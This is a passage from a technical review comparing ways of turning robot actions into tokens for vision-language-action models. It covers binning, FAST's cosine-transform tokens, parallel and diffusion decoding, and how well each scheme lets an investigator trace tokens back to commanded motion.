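Long sequences and slow decoding can't fully explain why binning failed. FAST rewrites a chunk of actions as a set of wave-like components, then merges common combinations of them into single tokens. When Pertsch and colleagues left out the merging step, the model had to predict hundreds of tokens per chunk, many of them zeros. This version did worse than full FAST but still better than binning on both tasks. The wave-like components put most of the information about a movement into a few tokens, whereas binning spreads it over all of them.

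The researchers repeated the shirt-folding comparison with OpenVLA, modified to accept several images and predict one-second chunks. FAST tokens again did much better than bins. The bins' poor performance is therefore unlikely to be specific to π0, although the same team ran both tests on the same shirt-folding data.

The spline experiment doesn't fully predict these failures. A one-second chunk at 20 Hz contains only 20 timesteps, and the binned model still drew good curves at 25 samples. One plausible reason for the difference is that a robot arm may cover only a small part of its range in a second, so its commands change less per step than a curve through four random points. Another is that the table-bussing model has to predict seven dimensions, or 140 tokens, from camera images.

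A robot may also stay still for reasons other than binning, since models can learn to stand still from the demonstrations as well as from redundant tokens. In some of the two-armed demonstrations, the robot hovered in its starting position before moving. Pertsch and colleagues found that policies could get stuck there if they always chose the most likely token, so the team sampled tokens with some randomness on the two-armed tasks.

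All these comparisons test binning together with autoregressive decoding. They use the same chunk duration for every tokenizer, but they don't show how a binned policy would perform with shorter chunks. The researchers were also testing a tokenizer they had designed.

### OpenVLA's trouble with DROID

Researchers disagree about why OpenVLA's token accuracy stayed low on DROID, which made up 10% of its training mixture. *OpenVLA* suggests that fitting such diverse data may require a larger share of the mixture or a larger model. Pertsch and colleagues attribute the problem to DROID's higher frequency, noting that OpenVLA worked well on the lower-frequency BridgeData V2 and RT-1 data.

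The copying argument fits this case poorly. OpenVLA doesn't receive its earlier commands, and the seven tokens of a command stand for seven different dimensions, so there is no previous timestep to copy. Copying would also raise token accuracy, but OpenVLA's accuracy on DROID was low.

A higher frequency could also cause problems by making the tokens noisy rather than redundant. At DROID's 15 Hz, a command covers a third as much time as at 5 Hz, so an operator's small hesitations and tremors may make up more of each recorded movement, and the model can't predict them from a single image. Compressing several timesteps together might help with this too.

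Pertsch and colleagues trained a successful policy on DROID with FAST tokens, and it performed simple tasks on three university campuses, in rooms that weren't in its training data. Their model had fewer than half as many parameters as OpenVLA, so a larger model wasn't necessary. But besides changing the tokenizer, they trained on DROID alone, used only the 75,000 episodes marked as successful, and removed timesteps in which every command was zero. Their success is consistent with both the frequency explanation and the suggestion in *OpenVLA* that DROID needed a larger share of the training data.

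*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) later compared action formats on DROID more directly. Evaluators at seven academic institutions tested seven policies on real robots. They chose their own tasks and scenes, and compared policies without knowing which was which. Over 4,284 runs, policies with more expressive action formats ranked above those that used simple binning.

Blind testing on tasks that other people chose makes it hard for a developer to favour one policy, so this ranking is stronger evidence than a laboratory's test of its own method. But Pertsch led work on both projects, so it isn't an independent replication. The ranking compares complete policies, so it doesn't show whether binning lost because the model learned badly or because it took longer to decode.

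*OpenVLA* also reports a weakness on dexterous tasks. On narrow tasks with a single instruction, Diffusion Policy moved more smoothly and precisely than OpenVLA. But Diffusion Policy predicts chunks of actions and smooths its movements over time, while OpenVLA does neither. Either difference could explain the jerkier movement, so the comparison is weak evidence about binning.

### Binning as a baseline in later studies

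Researchers at Harvard have since tested binning against their own tokenizer, OAT, in two related studies. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues trained the same small model with several kinds of action token. The table gives simulation success rates for binning, FAST and QueST, a learned tokenizer that compresses each chunk to eight tokens. Every chunk has 32 timesteps.

| Benchmark | Control frequency | Tokens with binning | Binning | FAST | QueST |
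|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 10 Hz | 224 | 14.4% | 23.0% | 48.2% |
| RoboMimic | 20 Hz | 224 | 39.5% | 24.0% | 66.9% |
| RoboCasa | 20 Hz | 384 | 27.7% | 13.2% | 52.3% |
| MetaWorld | 80 Hz | 128 | 14.5% | 7.1% | 17.9% |

Binning did worse than QueST on all four benchmarks, and the cause seems to be a learning problem. Liu and colleagues measured almost no error when they converted commands to bins and back, so rounding can't be the reason. Slow decoding is also an unlikely cause, since a simulator normally pauses until the next command arrives. The results don't separate the effect of binning itself from the effect of the long autoregressive sequences it produces.

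Binning beat FAST on three of the four benchmarks, which seems to contradict Pertsch and colleagues. Part of the explanation is that Liu and colleagues rejected any FAST sequence that didn't decode to a valid chunk, so FAST's scores in this table include a kind of failure that can't occur with binning.

Control frequency doesn't predict how badly binning does. The gap between binning and QueST is smallest on MetaWorld, which has by far the highest frequency, 80 Hz. But frequency is a poor measure of redundancy here, because the median MetaWorld episode lasts only 72 timesteps, or less than a second of simulated time, compared with 259 timesteps for LIBERO-10. If an arm completes a whole task in 72 commands, each command may differ noticeably from the last even at 80 Hz.

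Episode length fits the scores better. The longer a benchmark's median episode, the lower binning's success rate as a share of QueST's: 81% on MetaWorld, 59% on RoboMimic, 53% on RoboCasa and 30% on LIBERO-10. This would follow from the redundancy argument if longer episodes contain smaller changes per step. But a longer episode also gives a weak policy more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from, and four benchmarks with different tasks can't separate the two explanations.

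On a real arm running at 10 Hz, the binned policy put a ball in a cup in 4 of 20 trials and stacked cups in 8 of 20. QueST succeeded in 11 and 8 trials, respectively. Liu and colleagues attribute binning's poor results mainly to delay, since decoding a chunk of this size took about half a second on an A100. Delay probably contributed, but the binned policies were also weak in simulation, where delay shouldn't matter. The real trials don't separate the effect of delay from the effect of whatever made the policies weak in simulation.

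### Large models with the same tokens

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with two vision-language models, PaliGemma2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen3VL (2 billion). This time they padded or cut invalid FAST sequences in simulation so that every sequence produced some movement.

| Benchmark | Control frequency | Tokens with binning | PaliGemma2: binning | PaliGemma2: FAST | Qwen3VL: binning | Qwen3VL: FAST |
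|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 5 Hz | 56 | 20.5% | 17.0% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| LIBERO | 10 Hz | 224 | 14.2% | 70.2% | 0.0% | 62.8% |
| RoboMimic | 20 Hz | 224 | 7.0% | 62.0% | 0.5% | 27.5% |
| RoboCasa365 | 20 Hz | 384 | 3.2% | 44.4% | 1.6% | 32.8% |

The PaliGemma2 results fit the claim about high-frequency data. Binning performed about as well as FAST only at 5 Hz, where the chunks were also shortest, and did much worse on the other benchmarks. Even at 5 Hz, binning wasn't a strong choice, since QueST reached 54.0%.

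With Qwen3VL, binning failed almost completely on every benchmark. High frequency can't explain a success rate of 1% at 5 Hz, so something else in the setup must have contributed. The small model reached 39.5% on three RoboMimic tasks, while PaliGemma2 reached 7.0% on those three and a fourth. Even if the small model had failed every trial of the fourth task, it would have averaged about 30%. The same tokens therefore gave very different results depending on the model and how it was trained.

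The decoding method may be part of the reason. In the July study, the large models worked through one timestep at a time, predicting all its tokens in a single pass. As in RT-1, the dimensions of a command couldn't depend on one another, although they could depend on earlier timesteps. The models also predicted each token from the position that held the same dimension's token from the previous timestep. The value to copy was already at that position, which could make copying even easier to learn than in ordinary autoregressive decoding. Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

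Chunk length may also have hurt binning. At LIBERO's 10 Hz, 32 timesteps cover 3.2 seconds, so the binned sequence is more than three times as long as with the one-second chunks Pertsch and colleagues used. The study also used the same learning rate and batch size for every autoregressive policy, which is fair in one sense, but the best settings for 16 tokens may not be the best for 224.

Other binned models have done much better on LIBERO. In the *VLA-Trace* experiments, OpenVLA with no connections blocked succeeded in more than half of its trials on every suite. It predicts single commands and was trained on far more robot data. Binned models with other decoding methods also do well. Binning can therefore work on LIBERO, and the very low scores occurred with particular combinations of binning, long chunks and training.

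*FASTer* (2025), which proposes another compressed tokenizer, reports results for a binned baseline built on PaliGemma, the predecessor of PaliGemma2. The baseline's average success rate on LIBERO was 54.1%, about 40 points higher than that of the binned PaliGemma2 in the July study. It succeeded 31.2% of the time on the suite with the longest tasks, compared with 55.8% to 64.8% on the others.

The same paper lists two versions of π0 with FAST tokens, which averaged 85.5% and 94.2% on LIBERO. Binning is clearly behind on this benchmark, in line with the earlier findings. On four simulated tasks based on BridgeData, a 5 Hz dataset, the binned model scored 40.9% and the two FAST versions scored 32.1% and 76.5%. The two FAST scores are further from each other than binning's score is from either, so comparing binning with only one version could have made it look better or much worse than FAST.

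Several teams have found that binned tokens do poorly when a model predicts many timesteps autoregressively. But each team was also promoting an alternative tokenizer, and none of the comparisons shows a binned model trained until it stopped improving, so these studies don't establish that binning can't handle high-frequency data.

### Training on fewer timesteps

If redundancy between timesteps is the problem, removing some timesteps should help even without a new kind of token. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tests this. Its models use action tokens only for training, and a separate network drives the robot, so neither slow token decoding nor a model's tendency to repeat its own earlier tokens on the robot can affect the results.

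When binned tokens replaced FAST tokens and everything else stayed the same, the model did better than one trained on continuous actions alone but worse than with FAST. The binned tokens worked better when only every fifth timestep was kept than they did at the full rate.

This result is the most direct support from a robot policy for the idea that dense sampling weakens the training signal, because the bins stayed the same and only their spacing in time changed. But skipping timesteps also makes the sequence five times shorter, so the result doesn't separate the effect of redundancy from that of sequence length. The work also shares an author, Danny Driess, with the FAST study.

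For a two-armed robot at 50 Hz, keeping every fifth timestep would reduce one second of movement from 700 tokens to 140. Each remaining token would still set one number at one known time. But if those tokens were used to control the robot, other software would have to fill in four of every five commands, which no token would set directly.

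## Ways to keep one token per dimension at lower cost

Dropping four of every five timesteps shortens the sequence, but other software must then fill the gaps. Developers can instead keep every timestep and dimension, and change how the model produces the tokens or what each token represents.

### Predicting all the tokens in one pass

OpenVLA normally needs one pass per token because each token is an input to the next prediction. Kim and colleagues removed this dependence in OpenVLA-OFT. After the image and the instruction, they give the model one empty placeholder for each number in the chunk. Each placeholder can draw on all the others, whereas a token in the original model can draw only on earlier ones. A single pass then produces a distribution over the 256 bins for every number.

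On an A100, this cut the time to generate one seven-number command from 240 to 63 milliseconds. Predicting eight commands at once, or 56 tokens, took 74 milliseconds. The model therefore produces 109 commands per second instead of 4.2, but the robot executes each batch of eight before the model processes a new image.

Extra placeholders add little time because the GPU processes them together, as it does the image tokens. At the prefill speed Waseem and Hassan measured on an RTX 4090, the 700 tokens for one second of shirt folding would add about 64 milliseconds to a pass, while decoding them one at a time would take about 12 seconds.

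The best-known version of OpenVLA-OFT uses regression instead of action tokens, so its headline success rate of 97.1% on LIBERO isn't a result for binning. The table lists regression and binning separately, for versions that receive one camera image and the instruction.

| Version | LIBERO average | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, single commands, bins | 76.5% | 53.7% |
| Parallel decoding, chunks of eight, bins | 90.2% | 86.5% |
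| Parallel decoding, chunks of eight, regression | 95.3% | 90.7% |

The first two rows differ in both decoding and chunk length, so the 14-point gain doesn't show that parallel decoding improves the predictions. Kim and colleagues credit chunking with reducing the buildup of errors, which fits the large gain on the longest tasks. They attribute the further five points from regression to greater precision. The gap between bins and regression is smaller when the model also receives a wrist-camera image and the robot's state. *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 95.5% for bins and 97.1% for regression.

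Parallel decoding may also make long binned sequences easier to learn. An autoregressive model can lower its loss by copying the token from the previous timestep, but a parallel model has no earlier action tokens to copy. In *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 230 million parameters to predict 20 timesteps, or 140 binned tokens, in parallel. It succeeded on 88.5% of LIBERO trials, while Liu and colleagues' binned PaliGemma2, which decoded 32 timesteps in order, reached 14.2%. The two models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the gap, but the first result shows that long binned sequences can work.

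The detokenizer is unchanged, so the binned version of OpenVLA-OFT passes all three tests of traceability. Its probabilities are also easier to interpret, because none of them depends on the token decoded for another number. If covering the cup changes the gripper token, the change can't be due to a different displacement token.

### How two good movements can make a bad one

The same independence prevents the model from coordinating its choices. Suppose a bottle stands ahead of a gripper and to its right. Demonstrators can move forward at once to pass it on the left, but must first move sideways or back away to pass it on the right.

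| Route | Sideways | Forward | Share of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the bottle | 3 cm left | 2 cm | 40% |
| Right of the bottle | 3 cm right | 0 cm | 30% |
| Right of the bottle, backing away | 3 cm right | −1 cm | 30% |

The most likely sideways token is "3 cm right", at 60%, and the most likely forward token is "2 cm", at 40%. A parallel model that has learned these probabilities perfectly and always picks the most likely token will therefore move the gripper 3 cm right and 2 cm forward, into the bottle, which no demonstrator did. If the model samples each token separately instead, it will make this movement 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24).

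An autoregressive model avoids combining tokens from different motions, because the probability of "2 cm forward" falls to zero once it has produced "3 cm right". A parallel model can't do this, even though its placeholders exchange information during the pass, because the decoding rule picks the tokens only after the pass ends. RT-1 has the same limitation within a command. In a chunk of commands, the limitation also applies across timesteps, so the first command can start a route to the left and the second a route to the right.

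Kim and colleagues acknowledge that parallel decoding may be less expressive in theory, but they found no loss of performance. Their tests may not have exposed the problem. Regression also handles conflicting demonstrations badly, yet on LIBERO it did as well as a diffusion version that can represent several alternatives (95.3% and 95.4%). This suggests that LIBERO's demonstrations seldom conflict enough to affect the results.

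### Filling in the tokens over several passes

Discrete diffusion restores some of the missing dependence between tokens. Liang and colleagues start from OpenVLA and keep its 256 bins for every dimension except the gripper, which gets a two-valued token. During training, they hide a random share of a chunk's tokens, and the model learns to predict them from the visible tokens, the images and the instruction. When the model controls a robot, all the tokens start hidden. After each of 12 passes, the software keeps the most confident predictions and hides the rest again. It can also hide a token it kept earlier if the model's confidence in it drops too low.

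In the bottle example, if one pass fixes "3 cm right", the next can rule out "2 cm forward". But the model still chooses tokens within the same pass independently, and it must fix almost five per pass on average to fill 56 positions in 12 passes, so it can still combine incompatible movements. A later confidence check may catch the error.

Diffusion decoding has a small measured benefit over one-pass decoding on standard tasks. On LIBERO-Goal, Liang and colleagues report 96.8% for diffusion and 95.6% for one-pass decoding, a difference of six trials in 500. The benefit is larger when they paraphrase the instructions, which lowered the one-pass model's score by 8.0 points and the diffusion model's by 0.8. On LIBERO-Spatial, paraphrasing lowered the one-pass score by 1.6 points and the diffusion score by 1.0, so the advantage isn't consistent.

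Diffusion with twelve passes took 69 milliseconds per chunk on an H800, a variant of the H100, compared with 31 milliseconds for a single pass. Liang and colleagues list autoregressive OpenVLA at 136 milliseconds for 56 passes, but that is 2.4 milliseconds per pass, less than an H100 needs just to read the model's weights from memory. The figure probably covers a single seven-token command. At the 9.6 milliseconds per token that Waseem and Hassan measured on an H100, a full 56-token chunk would take about half a second, which would make diffusion nearly eight times as fast rather than twice as fast.

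Repeated passes take a lot of computation because every token can attend to every other, so the model can't reuse cached results when some tokens change. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-dVLA*, found that one diffusion model already tended to settle earlier timesteps first. They therefore grouped the seven tokens of each timestep into a block that can attend only to itself and earlier blocks, and cached each block once it was complete. The model can start a later block before finishing the previous one. This made several models 2.8 to 4.1 times as fast without reducing their success rates.

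In *Dynin-Robotics*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how far they could reduce the number of passes. Their model predicts five commands, or 35 binned tokens, and the software keeps every prediction above a confidence threshold. The table gives results for LIBERO-Goal on a B200, a data-centre GPU.

| Decoder | Average passes | Time per chunk | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaccelerated | 35 | 3,796 ms | 97.8% |
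| Blocks of 7 tokens | 5.1 | 384 ms | 97.7% |
| One block of 35 tokens | 1.7 | 130 ms | 97.2% |

Most of the speedup comes from using fewer passes, and the rest from faster software. Lee, Kim and colleagues treat LIBERO as a 20 Hz benchmark, so five commands last 250 milliseconds, and only the fastest decoder produces them within that time. The full process takes longer, because the timings exclude sensing, communication and generating the goal image, a step the model performs first by default. The fastest decoder fixes about 20 tokens per pass, which is close to fully parallel decoding. Its small loss in performance is another sign that LIBERO rarely requires tokens to depend on one another.

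Discrete diffusion leaves the mapping from tokens to commands unchanged, so it passes the three tests. A token's probability is harder to interpret, because it depends on which other tokens were visible when the model computed it. An investigator needs a log of every pass, including tokens that the software later hid again.

### Checking guesses from a smaller model

Speculative decoding speeds up an autoregressive model without removing the dependence between tokens. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them together in one pass. The software keeps the predicted tokens up to the first one it rejects, replaces that one with the large model's token, and repeats. If it accepts only exact matches, the output should be the same as the large model would produce alone.

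Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Spec-VLA*, applied speculative decoding to OpenVLA and made it only 8% to 15% faster. The draft model got even the first token wrong about half the time. They then accepted any guess within nine bins of OpenVLA's own choice on three LIBERO suites, and within five bins on the longest tasks, which raised the speedup to between 22% and 42%.

| Suite | OpenVLA | Exact matches | Nearby bins accepted | Speedup with nearby bins |
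|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 78.0% | 74.2% | 74.4% | 1.42× |
| Object | 89.0% | 89.0% | 85.0% | 1.38× |
| Spatial | 85.0% | 83.8% | 85.8% | 1.28× |
| Long | 52.0% | 50.8% | 55.0% | 1.22× |

Wang and colleagues conclude that accepting nearby bins doesn't reduce success rates. The table is consistent with that, but there could still be a small loss. On the Goal suite, exact matching should produce the same tokens as OpenVLA but scored almost four points lower, so differences of this size may be noise.

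This shortcut works because nearby bin numbers stand for nearby displacements, so the software can measure an error by subtracting one bin number from another. With a range of 7 centimetres, nine bins span about 2.5 millimetres. OpenVLA's usual tokens for an open and a closed gripper are 128 bins apart, so an error within the tolerance can't turn one into the other. *WA-SpecDec* (2026) describes later methods that adapt the tolerance to the robot's motion.

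Each accepted token still sets one number, so the scheme passes the three tests. But with relaxed acceptance, the token that moved the robot may come from the draft model rather than OpenVLA, and an investigator needs to know which. A 42% speedup would also raise OpenVLA only from 6 commands per second to about 8.5, which is far too slow for fast robots.

### Changing the bins and their symbols

Fewer bins give the model fewer values to distinguish but make rounding errors larger. Lee, Kim and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 bins on two simulated tasks from VLABench, choosing a fruit and inserting a flower. The last column covers instructions that describe the goal less directly.

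| Bins | Average error (range −1 to 1) | Token accuracy | Success, direct instructions | Success, indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.09 | 75% | 27.8% | 25.1% |
| 32 | 0.02 | 89% | 49.6% | 47.3% |
| 64 | 0.05 | 58% | 32.9% | 29.9% |

The model did worse with 64 bins than with 32, even though 64 bins halve the rounding error, so it must have predicted wrong bins more often or by larger distances. It had been pretrained with 256 bins, so each version had to learn new meanings for its tokens, which may account for some of the differences. The test didn't include 128 or 256 bins, so it doesn't show that 32 is better than the usual number.

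The number of bins does not affect the three tests, but a log must include it. With 32 bins over a range of 7 centimetres, each token covers 2.2 millimetres instead of 0.27.

MolmoAct keeps 256 bins but assigns a sequence of related byte symbols to them in order (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025, *MolmoAct Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space*). Neighbouring bins then start with similar embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, so the model has less to learn about which tokens stand for similar displacements. OpenVLA uses rare vocabulary tokens, whose embeddings have no useful order at the start of training.

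The MolmoAct paper says this substantially reduces training time, but the evidence is weak because it compares MolmoAct's 9,216 GPU hours of pretraining with 50,000 for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, a different model with different training. The symbols don't speed up decoding, and MolmoAct also generates about 100 tokens describing depth, and a sketch of the planned path, before its action tokens. Tracing an action token needs only a different lookup table, so the method still passes all three tests.

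Lee, Kim and colleagues put the order of the bins into the training loss instead. During pretraining, they average the bin centres $\gamma_k$, weighted by the model's probabilities, and penalize the distance from the recorded value $x$:

$$L_{\text{bin}} = \left|\sum_k p_k \gamma_k - x\right|$$

They add this term to the usual cross-entropy loss with a weight of 0.2. The loss is then higher for a prediction at the opposite end of the range than for one in the bin next to the correct one, which cross-entropy alone doesn't ensure.

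### Writing the numbers as digits

In *VLA-0*, Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues (2025) train a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to write actions as ordinary text instead of special action tokens. They rescale each value to an integer, usually from 0 to 1,000, and the model writes the integers with spaces between them. Developers can increase the resolution without changing the vocabulary. On LIBERO, the success rate was 93.2% with an upper limit of 250, 94.7% with 1,000 and 94.2% with 4,000, so raising the limit above 1,000 did not help.

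VLA-0 keeps one number for each dimension and timestep, but each number can take several tokens because the model's tokenizer splits numbers into digits. A value such as 512 takes three tokens, plus one for the space, and eight commands of seven numbers need roughly 200 tokens instead of 56. With a physical arm, VLA-0 ran at 4 Hz on an RTX 5090, a recent consumer graphics card.

A single digit token fails the value test because a 5 can mean 500, 50 or 5. It also fails the position test unless the reader counts the spaces before it, since the integers vary in length. Replacing one digit with another changes only one commanded number, but replacing a digit with a space can split an integer in two and shift every number after it. Some outputs can't be decoded into an action, because the model can write a word or the wrong number of integers. A reader can still trace each complete integer to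 one commanded value.

To discourage copying, Goyal and colleagues also randomly hide characters in the action text during training, so that the model can't simply continue a numerical pattern and has to use the image and the instruction. Without this step, success on LIBERO fell from 94.7% to 93.5%. In simulation, they also average overlapping predictions for each timestep, which makes each command depend on integers from several chunks. Without averaging, success fell to 92.0%.

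VLA-0 generates its numbers autoregressively, so its high score is evidence that a policy can predict this way and still do well on LIBERO. The study doesn't compare digits with bins in the same model, so the training method may explain the score more than the digits do.

### Separating direction from distance

Duan and colleagues change the numbers before binning them. In ordinary end-effector commands, the same path at twice the speed produces different tokens for every dimension that moves. Their method replaces the three displacements with a distance $s$ and a direction $n$, a vector of length 1:

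$$s = \sqrt{\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2 + \Delta z^2}, \qquad n = \frac{(\Delta x, \Delta y, \Delta z)}{s}$$

The displacement (1, 0, −0.5) centimetres becomes a distance of 1.12 centimetres and a direction of (0.89, 0, −0.45). Doubling the speed changes only the distance. The method splits rotation into an angle and an axis in the same way, so a command has nine numbers instead of seven, and each number still gets its own token.

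The change also preserves the direction of movement when datasets have different bounds. Suppose one dataset's vertical displacements range from −2 to 4 centimetres. An upward movement of 0.5 centimetres lies below the middle of that range and becomes −0.17 after rescaling. If the robot decodes that value with bounds of −3 and 3 centimetres, the robot moves down by 0.5 centimetres. Direction components already lie between −1 and 1, so they don't need bounds from a dataset.

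With the same small model and parallel decoding, the split raised LIBERO success from 88.5% to 92.3%. The effect of mixing datasets was clearer on simulated BridgeData tasks, where ordinary bins scored 40.0% and the new method 40.7% after training on BridgeData alone. After training on five datasets, they scored 33.0% and 43.3%. This fits the argument about inconsistent bounds, although ordinary bins still did better on two of the four tasks.

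The gains make the tokens harder to trace to motion. The distance token sets no single displacement, and changing it changes all three, so it fails the position and locality tests. A direction token fails the value test because a reader also needs the distance to convert it to centimetres. Rotation has the same problem, and only the gripper token still passes all three tests. An investigator has to combine the distance token with one direction token to recover any one displacement, although a person may find "about a centimetre, mostly forward" easier to picture than three displacements.

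### Tests at 20 to 50 Hz

Most of these results come from LIBERO. Liu and colleagues list its control frequency as 10 Hz, while Lee, Kim and colleagues use 20 Hz. At either frequency, LIBERO doesn't test fast, dexterous control, because the simulator can wait for the model. The BridgeData tasks, on which discrete diffusion scored 54.2%, come from a 5 Hz dataset.

| Method | LIBERO average (10 or 20 Hz) | Tests on physical robots |
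|---|---|---|
| Parallel decoding with bins | 90.2–95.5% | two arms: bell 33%, cup 20% |
| Discrete diffusion (Liang and colleagues) | 96.4% | two arms: bell 67%, cup 40% |
| Dynin-Robotics | 98.1% | one arm at 15 Hz: fruit and cubes, 78.4% |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | one arm at 4 Hz: blocks, fruit and cakes |
| Direction and distance | 92.3% | one arm: cubes, cloth, sweeping and a spoon, 73.3% |

In Liang and colleagues' two-armed tests, the robot pressed a bell or put a cup on a coaster. Each task had only 15 trials, and neither requires much dexterity. Their diffusion model ran at 9.69 Hz on an RTX 4090, which they consider fast enough for slow tabletop work. Duan and colleagues' cloth task is closer to the shirt folding on which binning failed, but it needs only one fold by one arm.

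MolmoAct may be an exception to this lack of evidence. On physical two-armed tasks, it made 22.7 percentage points more progress than π0 with FAST tokens. This suggests that binned tokens can control two arms, but the models were also trained differently, and MolmoAct has extra planning steps.

Kim and colleagues ran the clearest dexterous test in the 20 to 50 Hz range, using ALOHA at 25 Hz. OpenVLA-OFT folded shorts and a shirt, scooped food with a spoon and put vegetables in a pot, and it scored higher on average than every other method they tested. But this version used regression instead of action tokens.

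A binned version would probably be fast enough to do the same work. On LIBERO, the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT produced 108.8 and 109.7 commands per second. No one has tested whether the binned version would learn the folds, or whether its independent tokens would keep the two arms coordinated.

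## What compressed action tokens gain in length and lose in traceability

A FAST token does not correspond to one commanded number. Each token describes part of the shape of a whole movement, so an action chunk needs far fewer tokens than with binning. Using FAST tokens, an autoregressive model folded laundry with two arms controlled at 50 Hz, a harder test than any the binned methods have passed.

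### How FAST builds its tokens

Pertsch and colleagues convert one second of movement into tokens in five steps. They first rescale each action dimension by its 1st and 99th percentiles, as OpenVLA does.

The second step is the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses to compress images. It rewrites the $H$ values of one dimension as a sum of $H$ cosine waves, from a constant up to a rapid oscillation. In its orthonormal form, the weight or coefficient of wave $k$ is

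$$c_k = s_k \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} x_t \cos\left(\frac{\pi}{H}\left(t + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right), \qquad s_0 = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{H}}, \quad s_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{H}} \text{ for } k \ge 1$$

The constant coefficient $c_0$ is proportional to the average value over the chunk, $c_1$ describes a steady rise or fall, and later coefficients describe faster changes. Robot arms mostly move smoothly, so most of the later coefficients are close to zero.

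In the third step, the tokenizer multiplies every coefficient by 10 and rounds the result to an integer. Suppose the rescaled displacements along x over four timesteps are 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Their coefficients are 0.70, −0.54, 0.00 and 0.01, which become the integers 7, −5, 0 and 0. Undoing the scaling and the transform gives 0.02, 0.21, 0.49 and 0.68, so two non-zero integers describe the four displacements fairly well.

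The fourth step puts the integers of all dimensions in one row, with every dimension's constant coefficient first, then every dimension's next coefficient, and so on. Byte-pair encoding, a method that language models use to build word pieces out of letters, then shortens the row. During training, it finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the data, gives that pair its own symbol, and repeats this until the vocabulary has 1,024 symbols. A long run of zeros may become a single token.

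Byte-pair encoding is the only step that has to be trained, which usually takes a few minutes. Pertsch and colleagues also released FAST+, a tokenizer trained on a million chunks from many kinds of robot, which at least halved the number of tokens on robots it hadn't seen. An investigator needs to know which vocabulary a robot used, because the same token number can stand for different integers in different vocabularies.

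### Fewer tokens, but still one at a time

The savings are largest for fast robots with many joints. The table gives average counts for one-second chunks.

| Data | FAST tokens | Reduction compared with binning |
|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2, 5 Hz | 20 | 1.75 times |
| DROID, 15 Hz | 29 | 3.6 times |
| Table bussing, 20 Hz | 28 | 5.0 times |
| Shirt folding with two arms, 50 Hz | 53 | 13.2 times |

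FAST uses roughly 30 tokens per arm on most of these datasets, regardless of control frequency. Sampling a smooth movement more often adds coefficients, but most of the new ones round to zero.

Rounding the coefficients loses some precision. Pertsch and colleagues describe the errors of FAST and binning as comparable at these settings, but Liu and colleagues measured a larger gap in July 2026. On LIBERO, the mean squared error was 0.0003 for FAST and almost zero for binning. On MetaWorld, it was 0.068 for FAST and 0.001 for binning. FAST's accuracy can therefore vary greatly between datasets.

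Training on the shorter sequences also takes less compute than training a continuous model. Pertsch and colleagues trained π0 with FAST tokens on a large mixture of robot data, and it matched the original diffusion version, including on laundry folding, after a fifth of the GPU hours. On DROID, it also followed instructions more closely than the diffusion version, which often failed to follow them.

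The diffusion version is much faster at inference. On an RTX 4090, it typically predicts a second of movement within 100 milliseconds, while the FAST version needs about 750. The FAST version usually decodes 30 to 60 tokens, each requiring a pass through a language model with 2 billion parameters. The diffusion version refines its chunk in 10 steps, using a separate network with only 300 million parameters. A FAST policy can just keep up with the robot if it predicts the next chunk while the robot executes the current one.

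### One coefficient changes the whole chunk

Suppose the model outputs −4 instead of −5 for the displacement in the four-step example. At a scale of 10, this raises $c_1$ by 0.1. The four displacements change by about 0.065, 0.027, −0.027 and −0.065. If the bounds are −3.5 and 3.5 centimetres, these changes are 2.3, 0.9, −0.9 and −2.3 millimetres. With binning, a different token at one position would change only one of the four displacements.

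In a 50-step chunk, raising $c_1$ by 0.1 likewise changes all 50 values of the dimension, though none by more than 0.02. FAST therefore fails the locality test even before byte-pair encoding merges several integers into one token.

The four changes add up to zero, so if each displacement starts where the previous one ended, the gripper takes a slightly different path but finishes the chunk in the same place. Changing one binned displacement, by contrast, shifts every later position. Of the coefficients, only the constant one affects the total distance. Here the integer 7 sets it to 4.9 centimetres, and the −5 makes the gripper speed up along the way. A reader may learn more from these two numbers than from the separate displacements, especially when a chunk has 50 timesteps.

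Sudden events are harder to trace with FAST. Suppose that in the same chunk a gripper value of 1 means closed and −1 means open, and the gripper opens at the third timestep. Its values are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and its coefficients round to 0, 18, 0 and −8. No single coefficient represents the opening. The decoded value at the third timestep is about −1.01, with −0.49 coming from the 18 and −0.52 from the −8.

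An engineer can calculate these contributions exactly, because the inverse transform only multiplies the coefficients by fixed weights and adds the results. FAST therefore still allows a form of tracing, by splitting each command into known contributions. But it fails the value test, because a reader needs all of a dimension's coefficients to find one command.

### Several dimensions in one token

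Interleaving the displacement and gripper integers from low to high frequency gives the row 7, 0, −5, 18, 0, 0, 0, −8. Suppose the vocabulary has tokens for the groups (7, 0), (−5, 18), (0, 0, 0) and (−8). Four tokens then describe eight commanded numbers. Replacing the second token with one for (−4, 17) would change all eight numbers, because that token affects both the displacement and the gripper at all four timesteps.

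The second token's probability also covers both dimensions. If the model assigns nearly all its probability to opening the gripper but is split between −5 and −4 for the displacement, the tokens for (−5, 18) and (−4, 18) may each get a probability of about 0.5. An investigator could misread that 0.5 as uncertainty about the gripper. To recover the gripper's probability, they would have to add up the probabilities of all continuations that give the same gripper coefficients, including those that group the integers into tokens differently.

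A token's place in the sequence doesn't identify its dimensions either. The reader has to expand all the earlier tokens and count their integers to find where a given token begins. Even then, the position gives a dimension and a wave, not a timestep, so FAST fails the position test.

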